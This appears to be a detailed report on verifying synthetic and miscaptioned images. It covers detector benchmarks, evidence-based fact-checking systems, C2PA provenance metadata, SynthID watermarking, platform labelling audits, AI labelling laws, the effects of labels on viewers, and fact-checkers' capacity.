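RAMA was 91% accurate on 1,000 pictures with captions. Adding search results raised the accuracy of one of its models from 76% to 82%, but rewording the instructions instead raised it to 83%. An earlier network trained partly on synthetic examples had reached 93%. Many of the mismatches in this test may be recognisable without a search, in which case the test understates how much searching would help when only the date in a caption is wrong.

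### Does a detector's verdict help?

Many organisations use detectors to moderate content, and some automated fact-checking systems use detector output as evidence. Sagar and colleagues tested on two datasets whether this evidence helps fact-checking.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced *MMFakeBench*, a set of 11,000 image-text pairs. The text is false in 30% of them, the picture and text don't match in another 30%, and 30% are real. In the remaining 10%, the text is true but an altered or generated picture contradicts the facts. For example, one true caption about boats on the Thames led to a request for a picture with the Queen's face in the river.

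Shao, Wu and Liu (2023) introduced the other dataset, DGM4, in *Detecting and Grounding Multi-Modal Media Manipulation*. They started with captioned news photographs of people and used software to swap faces, change expressions, replace captions or reverse the sentiment of the wording. The dataset contains 230,000 image-caption pairs, about a third of them unaltered.

The table shows the F1 scores of five detectors, of the evidence-based system, and of a hybrid that also received a detector's output.

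| System | MMFakeBench | DGM4 |
|---|---|---|
| GRAMNet | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| BNext-M | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| NPR | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| FatFormer | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| ProDet | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Evidence-based system with detector output | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Evidence-based system alone | 0.81 | 0.55 |

Sagar and colleagues report that the detectors scored 0.26 to 0.53 on MMFakeBench and 0.33 to 0.49 on DGM4, and that adding detector output lowered scores by 0.04 to 0.08. On MMFakeBench, the hybrid missed more false pairs and wrongly flagged more true ones.

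The hybrid received the detector's verdict and confidence as ordinary evidence before its search began, and the debaters and the judge received them too. This could do harm because "real" is the correct verdict on an authentic photograph even if its caption is false, but a language model may treat that verdict as support for the caption.

A detector's confident mistake can also lead a system to stop checking a picture too soon. In one DGM4 image-text pair, software had swapped a face convincingly, and the detector rated the picture as real with high confidence. Both debaters cited the detector, and the system stopped examining the picture, confirmed that the text was accurate, and ruled the whole pair real.

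A weak detector can be harmless if the system discounts its output properly. Suppose a detector labels 96% of unaltered images and 90% of altered ones as real. A "real" label then multiplies the odds that an image is altered by 0.90/0.96, or about 0.94, so a suspicion of 50% should fall only to 48%. But a language model that receives "real, high confidence" can't make this correction unless someone supplies the error rates.

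### How far the result reaches

Detectors aren't built to judge claims, which partly explains their low scores on this task. A perfect detector that flagged only the 10% of MMFakeBench pairs with a true text and a false picture would catch one in seven of the false pairs. In practice it would catch somewhat more, because some of the false texts also come with AI-generated pictures.

The published figures also suggest that Sagar and colleagues graded the detectors and the evidence-based system against different labels, although they describe a strict side-by-side comparison. On DGM4, FatFormer's recall was 50%, apparently averaged over real and fake items, and its F1 was 0.33. A detector that gives nearly every image the same answer gets roughly these scores, and its accuracy is then the share of items for which that answer is right. FatFormer's accuracy was 46%, and in the dataset as a whole,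 46.5% of the pictures are unaltered but only 34% of the image-text pairs are wholly authentic. The detector's accuracy therefore fits labels for the pictures, while the evidence-based system's figures fit labels for the pairs.

If this is right, the detectors failed even at the task they were built for. The comparison between the evidence-based system and the hybrid is probably unaffected, because both sets of figures fit the pair labels. However, the hybrid's poor result would then mainly show the effect of relying on a bad detector.

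The test images and detectors are also old. MMFakeBench contains images from Stable Diffusion XL, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney V6, and the face-editing tools used for DGM4 date from 2023 or earlier. The five detectors date from 2020 to 2024. Newer generators may be harder to detect and newer detectors may be better, so the scores are a poor guide to either.

Detector output can help when a system uses selected detectors and learns when to use each one. In *MM-VeriAgent*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested candidate tools on 300 MMFakeBench pairs with false pictures and 300 real pairs. They kept only tools that beat or improved a general model, GPT-5-mini, which was 66% accurate on its own. Two recent detectors, DFFreq and DDA, were 94% and 91% accurate, while the older UnivFD was 31% accurate. The researchers then taught a small vision-language model when to use each tool through reinforcement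 learning, which rewards a model for successful sequences of actions.

The trained system's F1 was 85.1% with all nine tools and 82.6% without the four that examine pictures for forgery. The forgery tools therefore helped, the opposite of what Sagar and colleagues found, but the gain was modest and accuracy rose by only one percentage point. The system had trained on 10,000 pairs from the same benchmark, so it could learn how much weight to give each tool on this kind of picture. Before training, the small model's accuracy at identifying which part of a pair was false fell from 34% to 26% when it used the same toolkit.

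In *Agentic Mixed-Source Multi-Modal Misinformation Detection with Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that generates several lines of reasoning about a picture. A critic model uses a forgery tool's output to help rank them. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed this critic together with a similar one for text, so it isn't clear how much the forgery tool contributed.

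Sagar and colleagues' advice to treat detector output as an optional hint holds up well. Their broader conclusion, that pixel-level signals don't reliably help check claims, seems too strong given Li and colleagues' result.

### Benchmarks for generated images

Three projects from 2026 focus on generated images. EviLens, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, requires a system to check the situation a picture shows. *MIC* (Zeng, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIC-Bench, in which one detail conflicts with the caption. *SYNCRED-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether systems can recognise synthetic documents and screenshots.

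| Benchmark | Task | Size | Best scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| EviLens | Decide whether evidence supports or refutes what a picture shows, without a caption | 10,174 images | 81.6% balanced accuracy; 52.3% of verdicts correct with sufficient evidence |
| MIC-Bench | Decide whether a picture fits its caption, and explain any conflict | 8,812 image-caption pairs | F1 of 94.9%, or 90.3% with unfamiliar details |
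| SynCred-Bench | Recognise synthetic notices, screenshots and records | 600 synthetic and 450 real images | True positive rate of 75.2% at a false positive rate of 0.9% |

In EviLens, a picture's origin doesn't determine its label. Of the 3,114 "supported" pictures, 2,073 are generated images of documented situations. The "refuted" ones contain errors such as an invented meeting, a wrong number or a real event in the wrong year.

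An agent using Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest balanced accuracy, but a much smaller model trained by Wang and colleagues gave a correct verdict with sufficient evidence most often. This stricter measure matters because fact-checkers generally can't publish a verdict without adequate support. GPT-5.5, which judged the pictures without any tools, had a balanced accuracy of 75.9%, but only 3.7% of its answers were both correct and adequately supported.

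Generated images in the EviLens test are still mostly false. If all the supported pictures from the web were photographs, a perfect detector that treated every generated picture as refuted would have a balanced accuracy between 63% and 69%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. A second concern is that Gemini 3.7 Flash graded all the answers, including its own, and helped train the small model. Human grading of a sample would make the results more convincing.

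MIC-Bench is based on a method that human fact-checkers use. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a supposed photograph of Muslims praying on a road in Abuja, which a fact-checker exposed using knowledge of Nigeria's driving rules. To make similar cases, they used an image model to change one detail, such as a flag, uniform or road sign, in each of 4,406 captioned news photographs. The best system without special training scored 64%. CLIP scored 40%, little better than the 33% from giving every pair the same answer.

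A weakness of the design is that the edited picture is always the inconsistent one, so a model could do well by recognising traces of the image editor. Zeng and colleagues checked for this and report that their model did not rely only on whether a picture looked AI-generated, but it did noticeably worse on pictures from a different generator. Of the 30 errors they examined by hand, 11 involved a missed cultural detail, the most common problem.

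SynCred-Bench tests models on images that contain the whole claim, such as a forged notice that an exam has been postponed. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call the persuasive power of these images "synthetic credibility". It comes from both official-looking layouts and signs of handling, such as scanner shadows or the glare on a photographed screen. Models often treated these features as proof of authenticity. When they missed a fake, 66% of their explanations mentioned its structured layout.

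Hive scored best in this test. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best general model, catching 69.5% of the fakes and wrongly flagging 4% of the real images. Groups of five students, deciding by majority vote, caught 63% of the fakes but also flagged 27% of the real images.

The researchers argue that checking such a picture means detecting whether it is synthetic. That seems wrong for the exam notice, since anyone can look at the exam board's website. The argument is more convincing for a private bank statement, which has no public counterpart. As they acknowledge, their benchmark doesn't test whether what a picture says is true.

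### One picture, two approaches

The generated picture of Nicolás Maduro in US custody shows how the approaches differ. Suppose someone posts it with the words "US forces have captured Maduro".

A detector examines only the file. Suppose a true report is posted with a synthetic picture. If the detector returns 0.93, it has correctly flagged the picture, but a platform that hides every post with a high score would suppress a true report. If a screenshot has erased the traces of synthesis and the score is 0.20, the platform would leave the report up with its misleading picture.

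An evidence-based system could proceed as follows.

1. It separates the claim that US forces captured Maduro from the implied claim that this is a photograph of the capture.
2. A text search finds news reports that confirm the capture.
3. An image search may find the maker's own post about creating the picture with AI.
4. The system compares the picture with real photographs and finds that the military fatigues in it don't match.
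5. It concludes that the capture happened and that the picture is not a photograph of it.

The result depends on the first step. A system that checked only the caption would answer "true" and leave the picture uncorrected. A detector could help, since a high score is a good reason to check whether the picture is a photograph, as long as the system doesn't treat the score as evidence against the capture itself.

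The benchmarks would label this post differently. It would probably count as fake under MMFakeBench's rules, because the text is true but the picture contradicts the facts. MIC-Bench would class it as an inconsistency in clothing. EviLens could mark it as refuted because of the fatigues, but would mark a generated picture with accurate details as supported. SynCred-Bench treats any synthetic image as untrustworthy evidence. Readers would learn more from separate verdicts on the event and the picture than from any of these labels.

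### When there is no evidence yet

The second step works only after someone has reported the capture. A search in the first minutes after an event may find nothing, but an empty result becomes stronger evidence that the event was invented as time passes. Suppose a real attack on an airport has a 95% chance of lacking published confirmation after ten minutes but only a 5% chance after a day, and an invented attack never gets any. If the attack is equally likely to be real or invented before the search, finding nothing after ten minutes raises the chance that it is invented to just 51%, while finding nothing after a day raises it to 95%.

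Early search results can be misleading. Ten websites may carry the same claim because they all copied one post, so a system has to count independent sources. If the claim is about an attack on an airport, the system also has to notice when a page describes an earlier attack there.

Automatic systems often give a verdict even when they lack sufficient evidence. When Wang and colleagues removed web search from their trained model, its balanced accuracy fell only from 79.1% to 74.4%. The share of answers that were correct and had sufficient evidence fell much further, from 52.3% to 35.9%. The model could choose only between "supported" and "refuted", with no option for insufficient evidence. The test also blocked fact-checking websites, which imitates being the first to check a picture, but ordinary news reports remained available.

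RAMA allows one of its three judges to answer "unknown". In the benchmark, the researchers counted this answer as a vote for "false", which would be a bad rule for breaking news. For real use, they suggest sending such cases for further review.

A model that doesn't search depends on what it learned in training. Zeng and colleagues tested theirs on pictures from 25 events in 2026. It still beat the other systems, but its lead was smaller when it had to identify and explain the inconsistency. General knowledge remains useful for new events, since a country's driving rules and the script on its road signs seldom change. Such knowledge can expose a careless fake, but a picture without these mistakes may still be false.

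Other recordings of the same event are often the best early evidence, especially if they come from people who don't know each other and show the scene from different angles. A checker can also ask the uploader for the original file and for footage from before and after the clip. Maps and weather records can show whether the scene is possible. A detector's score matters more at this stage because there is little other evidence, but the detector's error rates are no lower than usual.

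If these checks don't settle the question, the system should label the claim "unverified" and give the time of the last search. It can search again as new reports and pictures appear, but someone has to decide whether the post should stay up in the meantime.

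## Watermarks, signed metadata and labels

A camera or generator can record a file's origin when it creates the file, so nobody has to infer the origin from traces later. This record, called provenance, can be signed metadata stored with the picture or an invisible watermark in the picture itself.

### Signed metadata

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Its hundreds of members include Sony, Nikon, the Associated Press, Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok, according to a Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database. The metadata is called "Content Credentials". A camera that supports the standard would process a new photograph roughly as follows.

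1. The camera writes statements about the file, which C2PA calls assertions. They can cover the capture device, the author and any edits.
2. It computes a hash of the picture data, a short code that changes completely if a single pixel changes.
3. It puts this hash and the hashes of the assertions into one document, the claim, and signs the claim with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it.
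4. It stores the assertions, the claim and the signature in the file as a unit called a manifest. An editing program can later add a manifest that lists its own changes.

A viewer's software recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. The check fails if someone has altered the picture or an assertion since signing. The software also checks that the signer is on a list of trusted signers, because C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification bases trust on the signer's identity. C2PA (2025) describes a similar list for services that supply trusted time-stamps. A generator can sign its output in the same way, with an assertion that AI made the picture.

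Signed metadata does not show that the assertions in it are true. A camera signs whatever reaches its sensor, including a synthetic picture on a computer screen.

The metadata is "tamper-evident", the term used by imgkey, an unofficial guide to the standard. The Post's report calls it "tamperproof", which is too strong. Changes to a manifest are detectable, but anyone can delete the whole manifest, and platforms often do so by accident. When a platform compresses an upload, it writes a new file and may not copy the metadata into it. Copying the old manifest wouldn't be enough, since the compressed picture has a different hash. The platform would have to sign a new manifest that refers to the old one.

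C2PA partly addresses the loss of a picture's manifest with a "soft binding", a watermark or rough fingerprint of the picture that survives moderate changes. Software can use it to look up the manifest in a database, if someone has kept a copy there.

### How SynthID hides and reads a signal

Google's image watermark is the best documented of those in wide use. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks. An encoder makes tiny changes to the pixels of a finished picture, and a decoder scores how likely any picture is to contain those changes. The encoder works on the output of any generator. By October 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners.

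Training adjusts both networks to minimise the average of

ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), unmarked), while d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here *x* is an image, *f* the encoder and *g* the decoder. The function τ is a random alteration, such as a crop or compression, so the networks train on damaged copies. The function ℓ penalises wrong answers. The last part limits the visible difference *d* between the original and the marked image to ε. A higher ε makes the watermark easier to read after damage but easier to see.

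The decoder's score needs a threshold, and Gowal and colleagues recommend setting it by comparison with images that have no watermark:

p = (1 + number of unmarked images that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

where *n* is the number of unmarked images in the comparison. Suppose there are 9,999 of them and four score at least as high as the picture in question. Then p = 5/10,000, or 0.0005. A rule that reports a watermark whenever p is 0.001 or less would wrongly flag at most 0.1% of unmarked images, as long as the comparison images resemble the ones that people check. A similar comparison with marked images allows the system to give no verdict when a score is ambiguous.

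Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version for outside partners, on 10,000 photographs with 30 common alterations, including compression, cropping, rotation and added text. The table shows how many marked images the decoder recognised when each alteration was at its most severe setting and the false positive rate averaged 0.1%. WAM, an open watermark from Meta, had the best overall result among SynthID-O's competitors.

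| Alteration | SynthID-O | WAM |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 100% | 100% |
| **Reduced quality** | 99.99% | 99.38% |
| **Noise** | 99.96% | 100% |
| **Spatial changes** | 99.97% | 76.04% |
| **Combinations of alterations** | 98.06% | 55.96% |
| **Average over all 30** | 99.72% | 83.37% |

The watermark also contains a 136-bit message, which can identify the customer or model behind a picture. The message is more fragile than the signal that a watermark is present. After the harshest combinations, the decoder read about 89% of the bits correctly, so around 14 of the 136 were wrong. Some of the bits must therefore be used for error correction.

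These are a developer's results for its own product, on the kinds of damage it prepared for, so they provide little evidence of how well the watermark withstands deliberate attacks. An attacker can have another generator redraw the picture, which may remove the watermark, or can try to forge the watermark on a real photograph. A politician could use a successful forgery to dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks require a lot of resources. One defence is to store a fingerprint of every generated image, so that a watermark without a matching fingerprint raises suspicion.

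Outsiders can't always read the marks. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, looked for detectors from 13 companies. It found six and fooled five of them.

### What a mark does and doesn't prove

A valid mark is strong evidence that a file passed through a particular tool. Forging a C2PA signature is impractical without the signer's secret key. Watermark detection is statistical, so the reliability of a positive reading depends on how common watermarked files are. At the error rates in the SynthID-O test, about 91% of positive readings are correct if one image in 100 has the watermark, but only about half are if one in 1,000 has it. A platform that scans every upload would therefore need a stricter threshold, while a fact-checker with one suspicious picture can put much more trust in a positive reading.

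An image can pass through an AI tool and still show a real scene. Brightening a real photograph with such a tool may add the same watermark as generating a picture of an explosion. This problem arose when OpenAI's tool flagged the sharpened picture of the Fairford arrests.

A missing mark proves very little about whether an image is synthetic. Most old cameras don't sign anything, and people who run an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. Screenshots lose metadata. Gowal and colleagues suggest not marking some pictures, such as nearly uniform ones, because the watermark would be too visible.

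Provenance data also does not protect against a false caption, because the hash covers the file and not the words a user types above it. If the old footage of Dubai airport had come from a camera that signs its recordings, it would still pass every check when posted as an attack on Riyadh, and a badge confirming its authenticity could make the caption more convincing.

A signed date would expose the Dubai clip, though, if the platform kept the date and viewers checked it. That could matter quite a lot, since false captions on real images often misstate the time. But a date doesn't help with footage from the same day in another city, unless the camera also recorded the location. It also can't expose a false caption about who the people in a crowd are or why they gathered.

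### How often platforms display the marks

In the autumn of 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube to test whether the platforms would label them. They labelled 169, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label material from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos from its own tool. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped to develop C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the metadata but sometimes use it only internally.

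In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 new images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

| Platform | AI posts labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved. Labelling rates varied widely by generator. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry. If each company's tools supplied a third of the posts, LinkedIn labelled only about half of those from the other companies. Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to files from its meta.ai site, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. The device Indicator used for uploading also affected the result.

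A provenance label appears only if the generator adds a mark, the mark survives the upload and the platform displays it. If each step worked 80% of the time, about half of AI-generated posts would get a label.

The audits also tested the easy case, in which someone posts a file from a well-known generator without trying to hide anything, so labelling rates for deceptive material are probably lower. X, the source of much of the evidence on synthetic misinformation, wasn't among the five platforms.

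The absence of a label does not rule out that an image is AI-generated. If 16.3% of misleading images are AI-generated, as in the collection of X posts by Chrysidis and colleagues, and platforms label 33% of those and no others, an unlabelled misleading image has a 12% chance of being AI-generated. At LinkedIn's labelling rate of 67%, the chance would be 6%.

### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act now requires providers, the companies that supply generators, to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. The same article, Article 50, requires deployers, who use the generators, to disclose deepfakes. The European Commission defines "deepfake" to include realistic places and events as well as people, so a generated video of a burning airport counts.

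The EU AI Act's disclosure duty has exceptions. For evidently artistic or satirical work, the Act, as quoted in European Commission guidance, requires only disclosure that doesn't hamper enjoyment of the work. It doesn't treat people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers, so someone who makes a fake explosion for fun may have no duty to disclose it. The company behind the generator still has to mark the file.

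Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set a later deadline of 2 December 2026 for generators already on the market to add machine-readable marks, and that deadline has passed. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Both of Indicator's audits took place before the rules applied, so they don't show whether the law is working.

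A voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognised way to comply. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) reports that the code combines digitally signed metadata with an imperceptible watermark, since no single technique is enough. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that one layer is enough for free-form text and for AI built into some closed physical products.

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the code, and 103 of them had signed the part for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). Signatories include Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) mentions a trial tool for checking whether an image came from Meta AI. The companies behind Grok, Midjourney, Seedance and Wan were not on the list, but they still have to follow the Act if they offer their generators in the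 EU.

Article 50 imposes duties on the suppliers and users of generators, not on platforms that only display other people's posts. A lot of synthetic media could therefore carry marks that platforms don't show.

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, place duties on platforms as well as AI generation services. The services must put a hidden label in the metadata of what they generate, and add a label that people can see or hear if the content might mislead the public. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell viewers when content carries it. They must also mark a post as suspected AI content if they find other signs of generation.

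California's AI Transparency Act also requires large generators to embed hidden disclosures and offer a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment set the starting date for these requirements at 2 August 2026. From 1 January 2027, large platforms are due to show users the provenance data they find. India, South Korea and Vietnam have also approved or prepared rules on AI labels, according to Indicator.

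These laws are easier to enforce against companies than against anonymous propagandists. A person who runs an open model without its watermark can ignore the laws at little risk, and such people probably make some of the most harmful fakes.

### What labels do to viewers

Even a correct label is useful only if it affects what people believe. In *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025) at the University of Amsterdam tested whether labels do so, using a representative sample of 1,018 Dutch people. They made ten pictures for false posts with Grok, the generator on X. Five exaggerated the effects of climate change, and one of these showed the Frisian Islands under water. The other five were about immigration, and one showed refugees pitching tents in a public park.

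Each participant saw one post, with an AI label, a fact-check label, a community note or no label. The wording was otherwise the same. Every label identified the photo as AI-generated and the claim as misleading. Participants then rated the photo's credibility and their belief in the claim on seven-point scales.

| Label | Credibility of the picture | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.72 | 3.07 |
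| AI label | 3.50 | 2.84 |
| Fact-check label | 3.46 | 2.76 |
| Community note | 3.33 | 2.69 |

The differences among the four groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.069 for credibility and 0.14 for belief). Weikmann and colleagues conclude that labels are ineffective across the two topics combined, and that AI-generated pictures are harder to correct than text.

That conclusion seems too pessimistic. All three labels had lower averages than no label on both measures, and a test of four separate groups can miss a small effect shared by three of them. Pooling the three labels, and assuming equal group sizes, gives a difference from no label of about 0.3 points on each measure. Chance alone would produce differences that large only about 2% to 3% of the time. This calculation is only suggestive because it was done after the results were known, but it fits earlier research in which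 warning labels had modest effects. Belief was also low to begin with, which left little room for it to fall.

The clearest result was for immigration, where a community note lowered belief in the claims from 3.31 to 2.56, a small to medium effect. The note reduced the pictures' credibility most among people with little trust in fact-checkers and people with strong anti-immigration views, who had already found the pictures more credible. For climate change, the main analysis found no reliable effect of any label. However, the study analysed the topics separately, so finding a significant effect for only one doesn't establish that the topics differ. The notes may also have worked because their heading, "Readers added context", sounds less like an attempt to persuade.

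Unlike the labels in Amsterdam, an ordinary AI label doesn't call the claim misleading. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of label on more than 7,000 Americans in *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*. All the labels lowered belief in the claims, but those that only disclosed the use of AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post, such as by sharing it. An AI label may therefore do more to change beliefs than to slow the spread of a fake.

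Labels can also make people doubt true information. Weikmann and colleagues cite research by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi in which people became more sceptical of headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when they were true. A label on the generated picture of Maduro in custody might lead some viewers to doubt that US forces had captured him.

Labelling only some fakes may make the rest more believable. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) put warnings on some false headlines and left others unmarked. People found the unmarked false headlines more accurate than they did when there were no warnings, and were more willing to share them. The experiments tested fact-checkers' warnings on news headlines, so AI labels could have a smaller effect. But viewers may well also infer that unlabelled pictures are real, and at the labelling rates in Indicator's audits,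 this would make most of the synthetic posts on some platforms more believable.

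## What professional fact-checkers can handle

Watermarks and signed metadata can settle some cases in minutes, but many suspicious files have neither, and fact-checkers have to examine those by hand. Their checking capacity is the number of items they can verify in a given time with their staff, tools and money. Synthetic media can strain this capacity by adding items to check and making each check take longer.

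### From first sighting to published check

In June 2025 Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran. Israel's foreign minister posted a clip on X that appeared to show a precise strike blowing apart the prison gates. The real attack was far less precise. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, forensic analysis suggests the clip was probably made with AI.

A fact-checking desk usually finds such a clip by monitoring social media or through a reader's tip. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), a survey of 141 organisations, 78.1% of respondents named Meta's platforms as a source of the falsehoods they dealt with, about 60% named X, and almost as many named TikTok. When a clip first reaches the desk, nobody there knows whether it is old, edited or generated. During the war between Israel and Iran, broadcasters' fact-checkers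 had to sort through old videos and deepfakes together, according to Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch*.

An editor then decides whether to check the clip, based mainly on how many people are seeing it and what might happen if they believe it. The Evin clip would have been an easy choice because a foreign minister had posted it. Monitoring and choosing what to check should not take much longer for a synthetic clip than for a reused one.

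When fact-checkers search for the source of a new synthetic clip, there may be no older copy to find, so they have to decide when to give up. In the Evin case, the search led to a 2021 article with still images of the gates that also appeared in the clip. Someone could have used AI to turn those images into a video.

Geolocation would not have exposed the Evin clip, because it showed the real prison's gates. A checker would have had to look for details that should have changed since 2021, such as trees or signs. If a street is invented, a checker can compare it with maps for hours without finding a match. Independent evidence is also getting scarcer. *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarises interviews in which Alison Killing of the *Financial Times* said that far less open-source footage comes out of Iran and Gaza than came out of Syria and Ukraine. The satellite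 company Planet Labs stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East in April 2026.

Running a detector takes minutes, but interpreting the result can take much longer. Many detectors look for faked faces, so they are of little use for explosions and fires. Wojciak and anlen (2025), in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, give the Evin clip as an example. They also describe a video presented as evidence against protesters in Georgia. A detector flagged it as AI, but experts found that the detector was reacting to blurred areas and to a red circle that an editor had added as a highlight. Henk van Ess, who runs ImageWhisperer, warns about images that are authentic except for one altered detail, such as a badge on a uniform. He thinks neither a detector nor traditional detective work is enough on its own for these images.

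If the evidence is still unclear, the desk can ask outside experts. In the Evin case, WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force supported the finding. The desk then has to explain its conclusion to readers. It can show the older copy of a reused clip, with its date, but for a synthetic clip it often has to describe several indirect signs and say how certain it is. The signs of manipulation were clear in a video of Burkina Faso's leader, Ibrahim Traoré, but fact-checkers still asked the Force for a detailed analysis because they wanted to teach readers to recognise such signs.

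The table compares the two kinds of check. The time differences are inferred from published cases because fact-checkers rarely publish how long each step took.

| Step | Reused clip | New synthetic clip | Likely time for the synthetic clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring and choice** | Origin unknown | Origin unknown | About the same |
| **Search for a source** | Often finds an older copy | May find nothing | Longer, unless the maker left a label |
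| **Geolocation** | Finds the real place | Finds no match, or a real place with a false event | Longer, unless a mistake is obvious |
| **Detector or watermark reader** | Rarely necessary | Quick to run, sometimes hard to interpret | Longer, but a watermark can shorten the whole check |
| **Expert opinion** | Rarely necessary | Useful if the evidence conflicts | Longer, by an unknown amount |
| **Publication** | Shows the older copy | Explains indirect evidence | Longer |

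Some synthetic clips are quicker to check than reused ones. Fact-checkers can establish where a synthetic file came from within minutes if it has a maker's label or a positive watermark reading, whereas tracing a reused clip may require searching through years of old footage.

Synthetic media also create work for fact-checkers when the footage is real. A vice-presidential candidate in Ghana dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake. The Force's experts confirmed that the video was authentic but found this hard to demonstrate because, as anlen and Wojciak (2025) explain in *TRIED*, it is harder to prove that nobody has manipulated a file than to find signs that somebody has. People can also circulate dubious forensic evidence. In *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, anlen and Alimardani (2026) reproduce a purported heatmap analysis of a photo from Iran. A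 desk that received both would have to check the analysis as well as the photo.

### The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force

WITNESS launched the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023 to give journalists, fact-checkers and human rights defenders access to forensic experts and better tools. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network, the pilot involved about 40 experts from universities and companies. They analysed dozens of clips and chose six high-impact cases for deeper investigation.

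The Force takes some of the hardest cases, according to WITNESS's *Expression of interest*. WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* reports that 64% of the Force's cases by spring 2025 were audio recordings, 31% were videos and 5% were images. About 30% came from Africa, 28% each from Asia and Europe, and 14% from Latin America. The overview doesn't give the total number of cases.

Advanced detection tools failed to give reliable results in 36% of the cases. This is a poor estimate of how often detectors fail in general, because fact-checking desks can usually settle easy cases without the Force. In 33% of cases, experts used other methods, such as examining metadata or tracking related accounts, which sometimes settled cases that detectors could not. For example, detectors disagreed about a photograph of a Ukrainian soldier supposedly giving a Nazi salute, but a manual examination settled it. WITNESS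 has not published how many cases stayed unresolved.

Poor copies are a common cause of inconclusive results. A video that supposedly showed the Russian politician Vladimir Medinsky making an obscene gesture during peace talks had too low a resolution for the Force's detectors. One clip of an Israeli strike on Tehran was a recording of security footage playing on a monitor. The experts received an alleged WhatsApp conversation involving Evo Morales, a former president of Bolivia, only as a recording of the audio playing on another device.

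Other cases needed specialist knowledge. Detectors couldn't analyse a supposed radio conversation from Sudan's civil war, because radio sound differs from the recordings in their training data. A native Spanish linguist helped confirm that a recording of Morales was authentic. To test a recording attributed to the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure, one team generated an AI version of his voice for comparison. In Georgia, fact-checkers wanted to know whether a recording was AI-generated and whether the speaker was the priest named. A detector can't confirm the speaker's identity, since an impressionist's voice contains no trace of AI.

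WITNESS calls the Force's help "timely", but neither its overview nor Wojciak and anlen's review of cases from 2025 gives a typical turnaround time, so it's unclear how often the Force answers while people are still sharing the file.

The Force can examine only a small share of suspicious media. Its pilot handled dozens of clips, while the European fact-checkers in EDMO's network published 252 articles about AI-generated content in December 2025 alone. Most of those articles probably didn't need outside experts, but if even a tenth had, the Force would have received about 25 European cases that month. WITNESS considered expanding the Force and said that doing so would depend on resources and its partners' capacity.

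### Staff, money and closures

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) surveyed its members in February 2026 about the previous year. Respondents came from 71 countries and made up 77.5% of the network. Of these respondents, 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Organisations that cut full-time staff** | 14.9% | 38.3% |
| **Organisations that added full-time staff** | 42.6% | 23.4% |
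| **Average share of revenue from Meta's programme** | 45.5% | 34.3% |
| **Average share of revenue from TikTok's programme** | 11.9% | 5.1% |
| **Organisations with access to tools among their biggest challenges** | 44.3% | 30.7% |

In the same survey, 67.2% of organisations described their finances as vulnerable and another 8.8% said they were in crisis. These figures may understate the problem, since organisations that had already closed couldn't respond.

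The report's average revenue shares for 2025 add up to about 128% across all sources, so they can't all be shares of the same total. Each average may leave out organisations that received nothing from that source. The direction of the change is easier to trust than the exact share, because Meta ended its programme in the United States that year.

In a survey of fact-checkers, 49.6% called deepfakes and synthetic media a major challenge and 42.3% called them a moderate one. When respondents could select up to three of the year's biggest challenges, 89.1% chose funding. The published options for that question don't include synthetic media, so the survey can't show how fact-checkers would rank it against funding.

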